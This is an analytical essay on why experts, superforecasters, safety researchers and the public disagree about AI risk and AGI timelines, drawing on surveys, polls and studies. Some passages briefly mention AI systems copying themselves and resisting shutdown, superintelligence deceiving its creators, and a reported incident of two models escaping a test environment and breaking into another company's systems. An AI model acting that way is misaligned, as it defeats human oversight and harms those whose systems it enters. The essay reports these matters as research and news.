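The tournament's arguments did little to bring the two groups' views closer. Many participants were not AI specialists and had many other questions to answer, so perhaps they never reached the central points of disagreement. The Institute then designed a smaller exercise to allow more time for discussing them.

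### An adversarial collaboration

The Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute ran it over eight weeks in 2023 with 22 people who had very different opinions about the danger of AI. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. After discussing their reasons, they forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

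Neither side moved much towards the other. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. A crux was useful only if it would be answered by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would think about the risk after learning it.

In a hypothetical example, a concerned forecaster would raise their risk estimate from 20% to 24% if AI systems proved able to copy themselves and resist shutdown by 2030, and lower it to 16% if they did not. A sceptic would move from 0.12% to 1% in the first case and to almost zero in the second. The gap between them, initially about 20 percentage points, would widen to 23 in the first case, because the concerned forecaster would raise their estimate by more, and shrink to 16 in the second. The question's value therefore depends on how likely each answer is and how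 much it would surprise people.

One of the best real cruxes was a question of this kind, about whether independent evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as self-replication. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. Most of their disagreement did not come from different expectations about the next few years. They could still disagree about 2100 whether progress up to 2030 turned out to be fast or slow.

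Expectations about later decades mattered more. The Institute identified four of them as important sources of disagreement: how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

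The dispute over timing was about when AI would far surpass humans, a much higher bar than AGI. A sceptic can expect AI to match humans by 2060 and still think it will take another century to far surpass them. Different dates for AGI alone could hardly explain the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. If both groups had agreed about the danger once AGI existed, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would imply that they thought AGI by 2100 was about 170 times less likely than the concerned group did. Their chance of AGI this century would then be below 1%, whereas the median superforecaster in the tournament had put it at 75%.

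The two sides were much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics may expect the danger to come later, but because the question also covered more harms, it is unclear how much of the convergence was due to the longer period. The participants were few and were chosen for their strong disagreement, so the results are also weak evidence of how common each view is among experts.

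### A panel that tracks expected dates

The Institute now tracks such forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. Each month the Institute surveys more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also take part.

In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a demanding definition of AGI. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, because half of the 80% falls before that year.

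Superforecasters thus no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do. The definitions and the experts have changed since the 2022 survey, so the two surveys cannot show exactly how far either group has moved. Still, if later dates were the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, their estimates should now be close to the experts', and a remaining gap would need another explanation.

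The wording of an earlier question to the panel makes even expected dates hard to infer from the answers. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels, complete years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest description of the world, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

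The Institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a scenario can be the closest of three descriptions without being accurate, and that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two panellists with very different expectations could both answer 23%. One might be certain that AI will progress slowly but expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. The other might think there is a real chance of rapid progress, in which case nearly everyone would vote for it. The Institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its report to describe the answers as predicted votes.

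For the 2026 question, panellists estimated the chance that most of them would agree that AGI exists. Their answers are probabilities, but they still depend on what panellists expect others to think. Someone who believes that colleagues will be slow to recognise AGI would give a later date than the one when they expect it to exist.

In the first three surveys, the four types of expert made similar forecasts. The Institute compared pairs of groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases (7.8%), when chance would give about 5%. Forecasts varied much more within the groups than between them. A quarter of experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted 10% or less. Profession is therefore a poor guide to how fast someone expects AI to progress, which makes it less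 likely that academics and industry differ in surveys about risk because they expect different dates.

Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. On average they gave a 43% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or cars, compared with the experts' 63%. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The Institute weighted their answers to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age cannot correct for any differences in how engaged people think. These three surveys were mostly about progress and its effects, so they cannot show whether people who expected more progress were also more worried.

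### What podcast guests argue about

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied the reasons people give when they debate AI risk in public. They analysed 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately summarised what guests said about AI and broke each argument into its premises, and a third compared their results.

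The models then paired every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one and identified the root of each disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that did not depend on another. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the risk close to zero, argued that engineers can control AI through its design. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99%, argued that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models identified this conflict over control as the root. Both men also had opinions about the speed of progress, but agreeing on a date would not resolve their disagreement about whether control is possible.

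Each root belongs to one of five types: causal premises (what leads to what), forecasts (what will happen), factual premises (how things are or were), premises about the meaning of terms, and value judgements. The first version of the study, from December 2025, compared 26 optimistic arguments with 43 pessimistic ones. A revised version from September 2026 uses 87 optimistic arguments and 106 pessimistic ones.

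| Root of the disagreement about extinction | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast | 27% | 26% |
| Factual | 19% | 19% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Values or evaluation | 1% | 11% |

The forecast row does not measure the share of disputes about timing. It includes Yampolskiy's claim that superintelligent systems could deceive their creators, which gives no date, and excludes LeCun's claim that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures, which is classed as causal. The last two rows also changed greatly between versions, which suggests that the smaller categories depend on how the team sorts the arguments. In the revised version, "evaluation" includes disputes over whether it makes sense to give extinction a probability.

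The revised version's grouping of arguments by question is a better guide. One group is about how quickly AI could gain decisive capabilities, and contains 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments. A second is about whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control, and contains 29 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments. Two others are about human misuse and about whether AI would protect or replace humanity. The group about speed contains 56 of the 184 arguments in these four groups, or about 30%.

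Even that group is only partly about when advanced AI will arrive. Ten of its optimistic arguments are that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and nine of its pessimistic ones are that rapid progress could produce superhuman AI before adequate safeguards exist. These 19 are about a tenth of the 184. Many of the rest are about what happens after advanced AI exists, such as whether it could improve itself faster than people could respond, or whether a shortage of computing power would slow it down. The group also includes an argument that language models are little help in making biological weapons.

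Truong and colleagues concluded from their first version that the main conflict is between seeing AI as something people design and seeing it as a process whose results nobody can foresee. This is close to Field's distinction between tools and agents, which came from a different kind of evidence. The resemblance is encouraging, but both studies used language models to sort people's statements, and the researchers named the groups.

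The percentages are of pairs of arguments, not people. In the revised version, a single optimistic argument can appear in as many as 106 pairs, so one guest with an unusual opinion can have a large effect. To account for this, Truong and colleagues repeatedly resampled the arguments rather than the pairs. Forecasts were the root of disagreement about 15 percentage points more often than their share of all premises would predict. The margin of error was less than one point when the team treated every pair as independent. With resampling, the plausible range was 11 to 19 points.

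Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the arguments they offer in an interview may not be the ones that persuaded them. Someone who worries mainly because AGI seems close may still talk about control because it makes for a better discussion. The odds that a guest reached a pessimistic conclusion about AI rose by nearly half after ChatGPT appeared. Expected dates for AGI were moving closer over the same years, but Fridman was also interviewing different people, so shorter timelines may not explain the increase.

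## Safety researchers' expected dates and career choices

People who work on AI safety, or are considering it, have to plan around when they expect AGI, because that determines how long they have. All three people Gates interviewed who already worked on alignment expected AGI within 50 years, but the sample is too small to generalize to the field.

### What leaders in the field expect

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed attendees. Of those who replied, 59 agreed to make their answers public. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Most also gave a date for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030. Some said they would have given dates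 one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

The leaders surveyed gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Even so, their median is far above that of AI researchers in general, which was 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 10% in the December 2024 one.

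People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between expected date and risk estimate was weak, at −0.25. This is one of the few published figures that link individuals' expected dates to their own risk estimates. With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

The deadline of 2100 probably explains little of the link. Every respondent's even-odds date fell between 2027 and 2045, which left at least 55 years before 2100 for a catastrophe to happen.

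Half of the respondents chose a year from 2031 to 2036, and this narrow spread probably makes the link between expected date and estimated risk look weaker than it is among people in general. If the dates in a wider group were twice as spread out, the correlation would be about −0.46, assuming that each extra year until AGI went with the same fall in estimated risk and that other influences on risk varied as much as before. Selection may weaken the observed link further, because someone who expects AGI late is unlikely to become a leader in this field unless they think it very dangerous.

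### Where they would put more effort

The organisers also asked whether the field should direct more or less of its resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, was the problem with the most support. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

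Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Expected timelines may therefore affect priorities within the field even among people who think the risk is serious. However, the earlier group had fewer than 30 people, and the two groups may also differ in other ways.

The question was also ambiguous. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, while others may have voted for more of everything. Someone could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still answer "less" because other dangers get so little attention. The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had then recommended essays about AI-enabled seizures of power. The organisers accepted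 that the sample was selective but thought many people had answered before reading the essays.

### What alignment researchers think their colleagues expect

Safety researchers can be wrong about how soon their colleagues expect AGI. In 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop reported a survey of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, recruited nearly all the respondents through LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Respondents rated statements such as "I expect AGI in the next five years", and later estimated what the community as a whole believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did.

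"Did not expect" covers a wide range of opinion, since a researcher who gave AGI a 40% chance within five years could reasonably have disagreed with the statement or chosen the middle of the scale. Still, people with very short timelines were a minority, as they were in the later survey of leaders, of whom 22% gave AGI at least even odds by 2030.

Berg and colleagues did not establish why respondents misjudged the community. People who expect AGI very soon may write about it more, leading forum readers to mistake their view for the typical one. This mistake could shorten people's own timelines, since a newcomer who thinks that everyone better informed expects AGI within five years has a reason to expect it sooner too.

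Many people in and around the field take their dates from others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* says that most people have no time to form their own view, and recommends that they name the person whose view they have adopted. In a voluntary survey in October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and a related forum named the people they relied on most for AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. If many of the leaders surveyed in 2026 were also following the same few forecasters, their 59 dates are much weaker evidence than 59 independent judgements would be.

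### Why short dates in the field do not show what caused them

If safety researchers expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, it may be because people who expect it soon are more likely to go into safety work. Or people may go into safety work for other reasons and then adopt earlier dates from their colleagues. The table compares these two cases for 1,000 hypothetical researchers, 200 of whom expect AGI within ten years at the start. In each case, 40 of the 1,000 go into safety work.

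| Expect AGI within ten years | If dates affect who joins | If joining affects dates |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners, before joining | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Joiners, afterwards | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Everyone else, afterwards | 180 of 960 (19%) | 192 of 960 (20%) |

In both cases, a survey taken after people joined the field would give almost the same results, with half of the safety researchers and about a fifth of everyone else expecting AGI within ten years. The two cases can be distinguished only by the first row, which requires having asked people before they joined.

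To test whether short timelines lead people into safety research or whether working in the field shortens their timelines, researchers could survey students and engineers every year, starting before they choose a career. Each survey would record when respondents expect advanced AI, how risky they think it is, and what job they have. If short timelines draw people into the field, those who later join should already have had shorter timelines than their classmates. If colleagues in the field influence people's timelines, the shortening should come after they join. Some shortening would happen anyway as AI improves, so researchers would need to compare people who joined with people who didn't.

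Even in surveys that follow the same people over time, something else could explain a link between timelines and career changes, such as a book that both shortens someone's timeline and persuades them to change career. A training programme with more good applicants than places could award its last few places by lottery to test whether joining changes people's expected dates. Chance alone would decide who got those places, so a later difference in expected dates between winners and losers would be due to the programme.

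The AE Studio answers are public and allow a rougher check. An analyst could see whether the respondents who had been involved for at least two years, about 40% of the total, gave earlier dates than newcomers. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because most of the newcomers had arrived after the release of ChatGPT, when many people outside the field were also shortening their timelines.

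### Who is sympathetic, and what stops them

People usually come to believe that AI safety is a real problem before they enter the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* uses the 2022 AI Impacts data to examine which AI researchers are closest to believing this. Researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risk than their seniors. Those who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence or its effects on society gave higher risk estimates and wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

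Prior thought may be both a cause and a result of worry. The result for experience is less certain, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference in the 2023 wave. The regional pattern also changed between waves. In 2022, researchers with first degrees from North America gave the highest chances of a very bad outcome from HLMI, but in 2023 those educated in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment than others.

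The reanalysis also found that researchers in industry expected HLMI somewhat earlier than academics did. They were less likely than academics to see at least a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, but more likely to see at least a 5% chance that this would happen through humans losing control of AI. The second danger is part of the first, so a consistent group could not rate it as more probable. Different respondents answered the two questions, and chance differences between them may explain the contradiction. The results don't indicate that the group with earlier dates was more worried.

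*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* identifies practical obstacles for people who are already interested in AI safety. It draws on a survey from early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Academics mostly wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships, and worried more about funding. One of the people behind the survey recalled that many respondents had asked for help that already existed, and estimated that about half of them had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

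None of these obstacles is a belief about when AGI will arrive, which is to be expected in a survey of people who want to help. Anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away would have had little reason to fill it in. Expected dates could strongly influence who becomes interested while having almost no effect on which interested people find a job.

### A careers organisation changes course

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, changed its plans partly because it came to expect AGI sooner. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organization would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The first reason it gave was that AGI by 2030 is plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago." It also argued that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms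 were in place, and that 80,000 Hours could help more of them do so.

The earlier expected date led 80,000 Hours to decide to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It did not change how the organisation ranked AI against pandemics or nuclear war, because risks from AI had been at the top of its list of problems since 2016. A survey that asked its staff to name the world's most pressing problem in 2016 and again in 2025 might therefore have found no change.

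The reason 80,000 Hours gave is still weaker evidence than a comparison with what it would have done otherwise. Many of its staff already considered AI their most important subject, and they might have narrowed the organisation's work anyway as public interest in AI grew. One reader proposed that 80,000 Hours commit to returning to its broader approach if AI progress fell short of a set benchmark by 2030, which would test how much the date mattered. The organisation said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, but did not commit to a particular one.

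### How many people work on safety

Over the same years, the number of people working on AI safety rose sharply. One estimate put it at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. The same author estimated about 1,100 for 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. If both estimates are accurate, the total grew by about 40% a year.

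Some of that growth comes from better counting, as the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. The count is based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. The revised data show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, compared with fewer than 50 in the earlier version. A curve fitted to the revised data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year since 2010.

The headcounts don't record why people joined the field. Safety work may have grown because people expected advanced AI sooner, but more funding, more vacancies and a larger supply of people trained in machine learning would have had the same effect. AI companies were also hiring quickly, with OpenAI growing from about 300 employees in 2021 to roughly ten times as many a few years later. Connecting the growth in safety work with expected timelines would require asking new arrivals why they joined, and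 preferably also asking people who considered the field but went elsewhere.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. On the first day, SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories. They wanted the option to slow down later, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

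One reason the letter gives is timing. It states that the leading companies believe "they could be close to automating AI research", after which progress might become too fast for people to understand or control. Automated AI research could come well before AGI as most surveys define it.

The signatories' comments are more varied. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list, collects the 70 public ones, of which only about half a dozen mention a period of years. One engineer at Meta expected superhuman AI within 3–10 years, and an anonymous Anthropic employee described colleagues debating whether AI would be improving itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Many more wrote about the speed of recent progress, or about competition that makes it hard for any one company to be careful. Both concerns relate to time, but someone can worry about a race without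 having a particular date in mind.

Shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one signatory cited the incident as a reason for signing. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many people probably signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

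The news site The Decoder observed that the signatories also disagreed with one another. One OpenAI employee feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A Google researcher thought a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well prepared.

Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count of signatures as a share of each company's staff on LinkedIn: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, not seen the letter in time or preferred to stay out of it, and nobody asked them when they expected AGI.

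Signing takes more commitment than telling an interviewer that alignment sounds interesting, especially for people who criticise their employer's industry under their own names, but much less than changing careers. About a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous, and all of them were working for companies that build advanced AI. Some worked on safety there, but the list also includes recruiters and sales staff. People can evidently expect an early date and still help build the technology, so employment is a poor measure of concern.

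### When short dates discourage slow work

Expecting AGI soon can also discourage people from taking some routes into safety work. A doctorate takes about five years, so someone who started one in late 2026 would finish in 2031, two years before the leaders' median date for AGI. 80,000 Hours suggests that people in any field consider projects that produce results sooner. Yet many of the 61 people who answered a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, named a doctorate or another degree among their next steps.

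Whether to start work now or get a doctorate first depends on more than a researcher's median date for AGI. Suppose a researcher can either do one unit of useful work a year starting now, or spend five years on a doctorate and then do two units a year. Suppose also that only work done before AGI arrives counts, and that the doctorate itself produces no useful research.

| AGI arrives after | Start work now | Doctorate first |
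|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 0 |
| 7 years | 7 | 4 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 |
| 20 years | 20 | 30 |

Someone certain that AGI is seven years away should start work now. But someone who thinks five years and twenty years are equally likely does better on average with the doctorate (15 units, against 12.5 for starting now), even though it has a 50% chance of being worthless by their own estimate. People with early median dates can still have good reason to start slow projects if they are uncertain enough.

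The argument against such projects is that a year of work may be worth more if AGI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the danger may be greater. If each unit of work counted double in the five-year case, both choices would average 15 units, and giving that case any more weight would favour starting now.

Surveys of willingness to work on AI safety can underestimate the concern of people who reason this way. A student who turns down a doctorate in AI safety because AGI seems too close would look less committed than one who accepts, but may be more worried. Asking whether respondents would work on safety in some form would avoid this mistake.

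## Where the public ranks AI among its concerns

Pollsters ask members of the public how worried they are and what governments should deal with first. They rarely ask whether people would be willing to work in AI safety, because few could take such a job. Their questions are usually one of four kinds.

| Question | What people do | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about AI? | Judge AI by itself | Whether anything else worries them more |
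| Should AI risk be a global priority? | Agree or disagree with a statement | What would get less attention as a result |
| How serious is AI beside other threats? | Rate each threat on a list | Any threat the pollster did not list |
| What is the most important problem? | Answer in their own words | Most worries below the first |

The level of public concern about AI depends heavily on which question people are asked. In the summer of 2026, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but fewer than one in 200 named advances in technology as the country's most important problem.

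### A baseline from 2018

The survey in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a useful baseline because the same Americans rated AI alongside other threats and forecast when HLMI would arrive. The polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Each person estimated how likely five of 15 global risks, chosen at random, were to happen within ten years and how bad each would be. A global risk meant something that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population.

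The table gives six of the 15 risks, with averages from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Impact runs from 0 to 4, where 2 is moderate and 3 is severe. The last column is the product of the two averages.

| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Cyberattacks | 68% | 2.85 | 1.94 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 | 1.49 |
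| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 | 1.26 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 | 1.03 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only climate change had a lower impact score. AI came last on the combined measure.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. The 15 likelihoods add up to 841%, so respondents on average expected about eight global disasters within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that many people had chosen answers near the middle of the scale (40–60%). The same survey also gives a reason to doubt the 45% for AI. In a separate question about problems for governments and companies to manage, respondents put the chance of critical AI failures affecting large numbers of people around the world at 58%. The description of those failures included accidents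 that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Such an accident would be a harmful consequence of AI, so it cannot be more likely than harmful consequences in general.

People who ranked AI so low also expected very capable AI soon. Zhang and Dafoe defined HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe pooled the answers with the method that AI Impacts uses, the 50% date was 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers two years earlier. The researchers had a stricter definition. However, in a pilot survey with another definition, the public also gave much earlier dates than experts. (Pollsters have since asked the public about expected dates in several other ways.)

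If expecting HLMI early were enough to make people treat AI as a priority, it would have ranked higher. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that the average American may not have seen AI as a large danger, or that people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come some years after HLMI, outside the ten-year window. To support the second explanation, they noted that 34% of respondents expected HLMI to be bad for humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 26% expected it to be good, and 18% did not know.

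Zhang and Dafoe also worked out what the answers would imply if respondents thought only HLMI could cause global harm from AI. Dividing the 45% chance of harm by the 54% chance of HLMI gives a roughly 80% chance of harm once HLMI exists. Respondents are unlikely to have thought harm was that probable, since only a third expected HLMI to do more harm than good, so they were probably also thinking of weaker systems. They gave AI-assisted surveillance, for example, a 69% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years.

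Many respondents may have had only a vague idea of what they were rating. The questions about global risks came at the beginning of the survey. Zhang and Dafoe asked about everyday uses of AI later, and most respondents who were asked did not think that Google Search or Facebook's photo tagging used it.

Some group differences fit a link between later expected dates and lower concern. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave HLMI an average 48% chance of arriving by 2028, compared with 55% for everyone else, and they rated problems in managing AI as less important. But the gap in dates is small, and these respondents also knew more about computers and may have had careers that depended on them, which could also explain their lower concern.

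Another result suggests that people do not base their worries on forecasts for particular dates. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly set the period at 10, 20 or 50 years or left it open. On average people disagreed, and the period made no detectable difference. People who expect machines to take over more work each decade should be more pessimistic about the next 50 years than about the next 10. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect an early shock followed by recovery. About a quarter of respondents said they didn't know, so many may have had no opinion for the period to affect.

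### General worry in 2025 and 2026

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans feel more concern than excitement about AI's growing role in everyday life, compared with 37% in 2021. Excitement is stronger for only 9%, and 37% feel both equally. The survey of 3,488 people ran from 22 to 28 June 2026.

Most of the increase in concern among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, up to 2023. Concern has kept rising among younger adults, 55% of whom are now more concerned than excited about AI.

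Pew Research Center's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited counts the same as someone who is terrified. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders, asks how much people worry. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) describes its survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. In that survey, 37% said they worried "only a little bit" about AI's effects on their lives and society, and 19% did not worry at all. Another 29% worried "a fair amount", which leaves about 15% who worried more.

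Jamie E and David_Moss estimated the probability that a random respondent to the 2025 survey would be more worried than a random respondent to an earlier survey, where 50% would mean no change. The probability was 57–59% for two surveys from 2023 and 51% for one from summer 2024. Worry therefore rose modestly after 2023 and then almost stopped rising, although AI researchers moved their forecasts for HLMI five years closer in 2024.

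Jobs are a large part of the concern. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to *ΗΠΑ*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a mid-March telephone poll of 1,397 adults by Quinnipiac University. Of those polled, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier, and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points.

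### Naming the most important problem

Very few people name AI as a problem when they aren't given a list to choose from. Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone between 1 and 19 July. The most common answer was the government or poor leadership (28%), followed by immigration (12%), the economy in general (11%) and the cost of living (11%).

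The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In July, fewer than 0.5% of respondents, at most five or six people, gave an answer in that category. The share was also below 0.5% in the other months of 2026, except April, when it was 1%. Respondents could name more than one problem, and the July answers add up to 133%, which means many people who ranked AI second could have mentioned it.

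Some people who worry about AI may be counted in other categories. A person who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment", but only 1% gave that answer in July. Even if all of them were thinking of AI, the AI and unemployment categories together would come to less than 2%. Gallup classed another 4% as "other", which might include a few more people worried about AI.

Answers to this question can change quickly in response to events. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the long-running record of these answers, shows that 39% of Americans named an economic problem in early September 2001, but only 20% did in October, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. The economy had not improved in those weeks, but people were naming terrorism instead. AI's tiny share in July 2026 therefore reflects what was uppermost in people's minds that month and doesn't measure how many would support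 spending money on AI safety.

Lists avoid this dependence on what comes to mind, but they measure concern about AI only if the pollster includes it. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who call each of 13 national problems "very big", and AI is not among them. In April 2026 the highest shares were for money in politics (74%) and the affordability of healthcare (73%). The share for unemployment rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36%, which might partly reflect fears about AI, although people had other reasons to worry about jobs.

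Other lists rank the dangers of AI against one another. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked Americans how much risk there was of several harms as AI grows.

| Possible harm | Say the risk is high |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
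| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The public, like the AI researchers surveyed, ranks extinction below harms that are nearer and easier to picture. But a third of the public calling it a "high risk" is still a large share for such an outcome. That share is hard to compare with the 12% in 2018, because those respondents picked the one outcome they expected from HLMI. People can also mean different things by "high risk", and someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median among AI researchers in 2023, could reasonably call that high.

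### Agreement that extinction risk is a priority

Support looks much stronger when pollsters ask whether people agree with a statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published one saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

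That July, YouGov put the statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70% agreed. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites both results. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points between samples of this size, so it doesn't explain this gap of about 30 points.

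The surveys do not show why the students and voters answered differently. Harvard students are younger and more educated than voters in general, and many have reason to see AI as part of their future careers. They answered a year later, when the statement was no longer in the news. The students who took part may also have differed from other students.

The statement is easy to agree with because respondents do not have to choose between AI and the other two dangers. A person who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely might still agree, because preventing extinction sounds sensible. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey used an even easier statement, that AI and robots "require careful management". Some respondents saw a version that mentioned only AI or only robots. Across all versions, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, although respondents in the same survey placed AI near the bottom of the global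 risks.

### The habit of agreeing

Part of the 70% may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People may do this to be polite, to finish quickly, or because they have no opinion and the statement sounds reasonable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people would agree with anything and the other 800 answer according to their opinions.

| Statement | Agree from opinion | Agree from habit | Total |
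|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 500 | 200 | 70% |
| AI extinction risk should not be a global priority | 300 | 200 | 50% |

A pollster who used only the first statement would report 70% agreement. If a random half of the sample saw each statement, the shares agreeing would add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points would show that some people agree with whichever statement they see. Neither the YouGov result nor the Harvard one comes with a reversed version.

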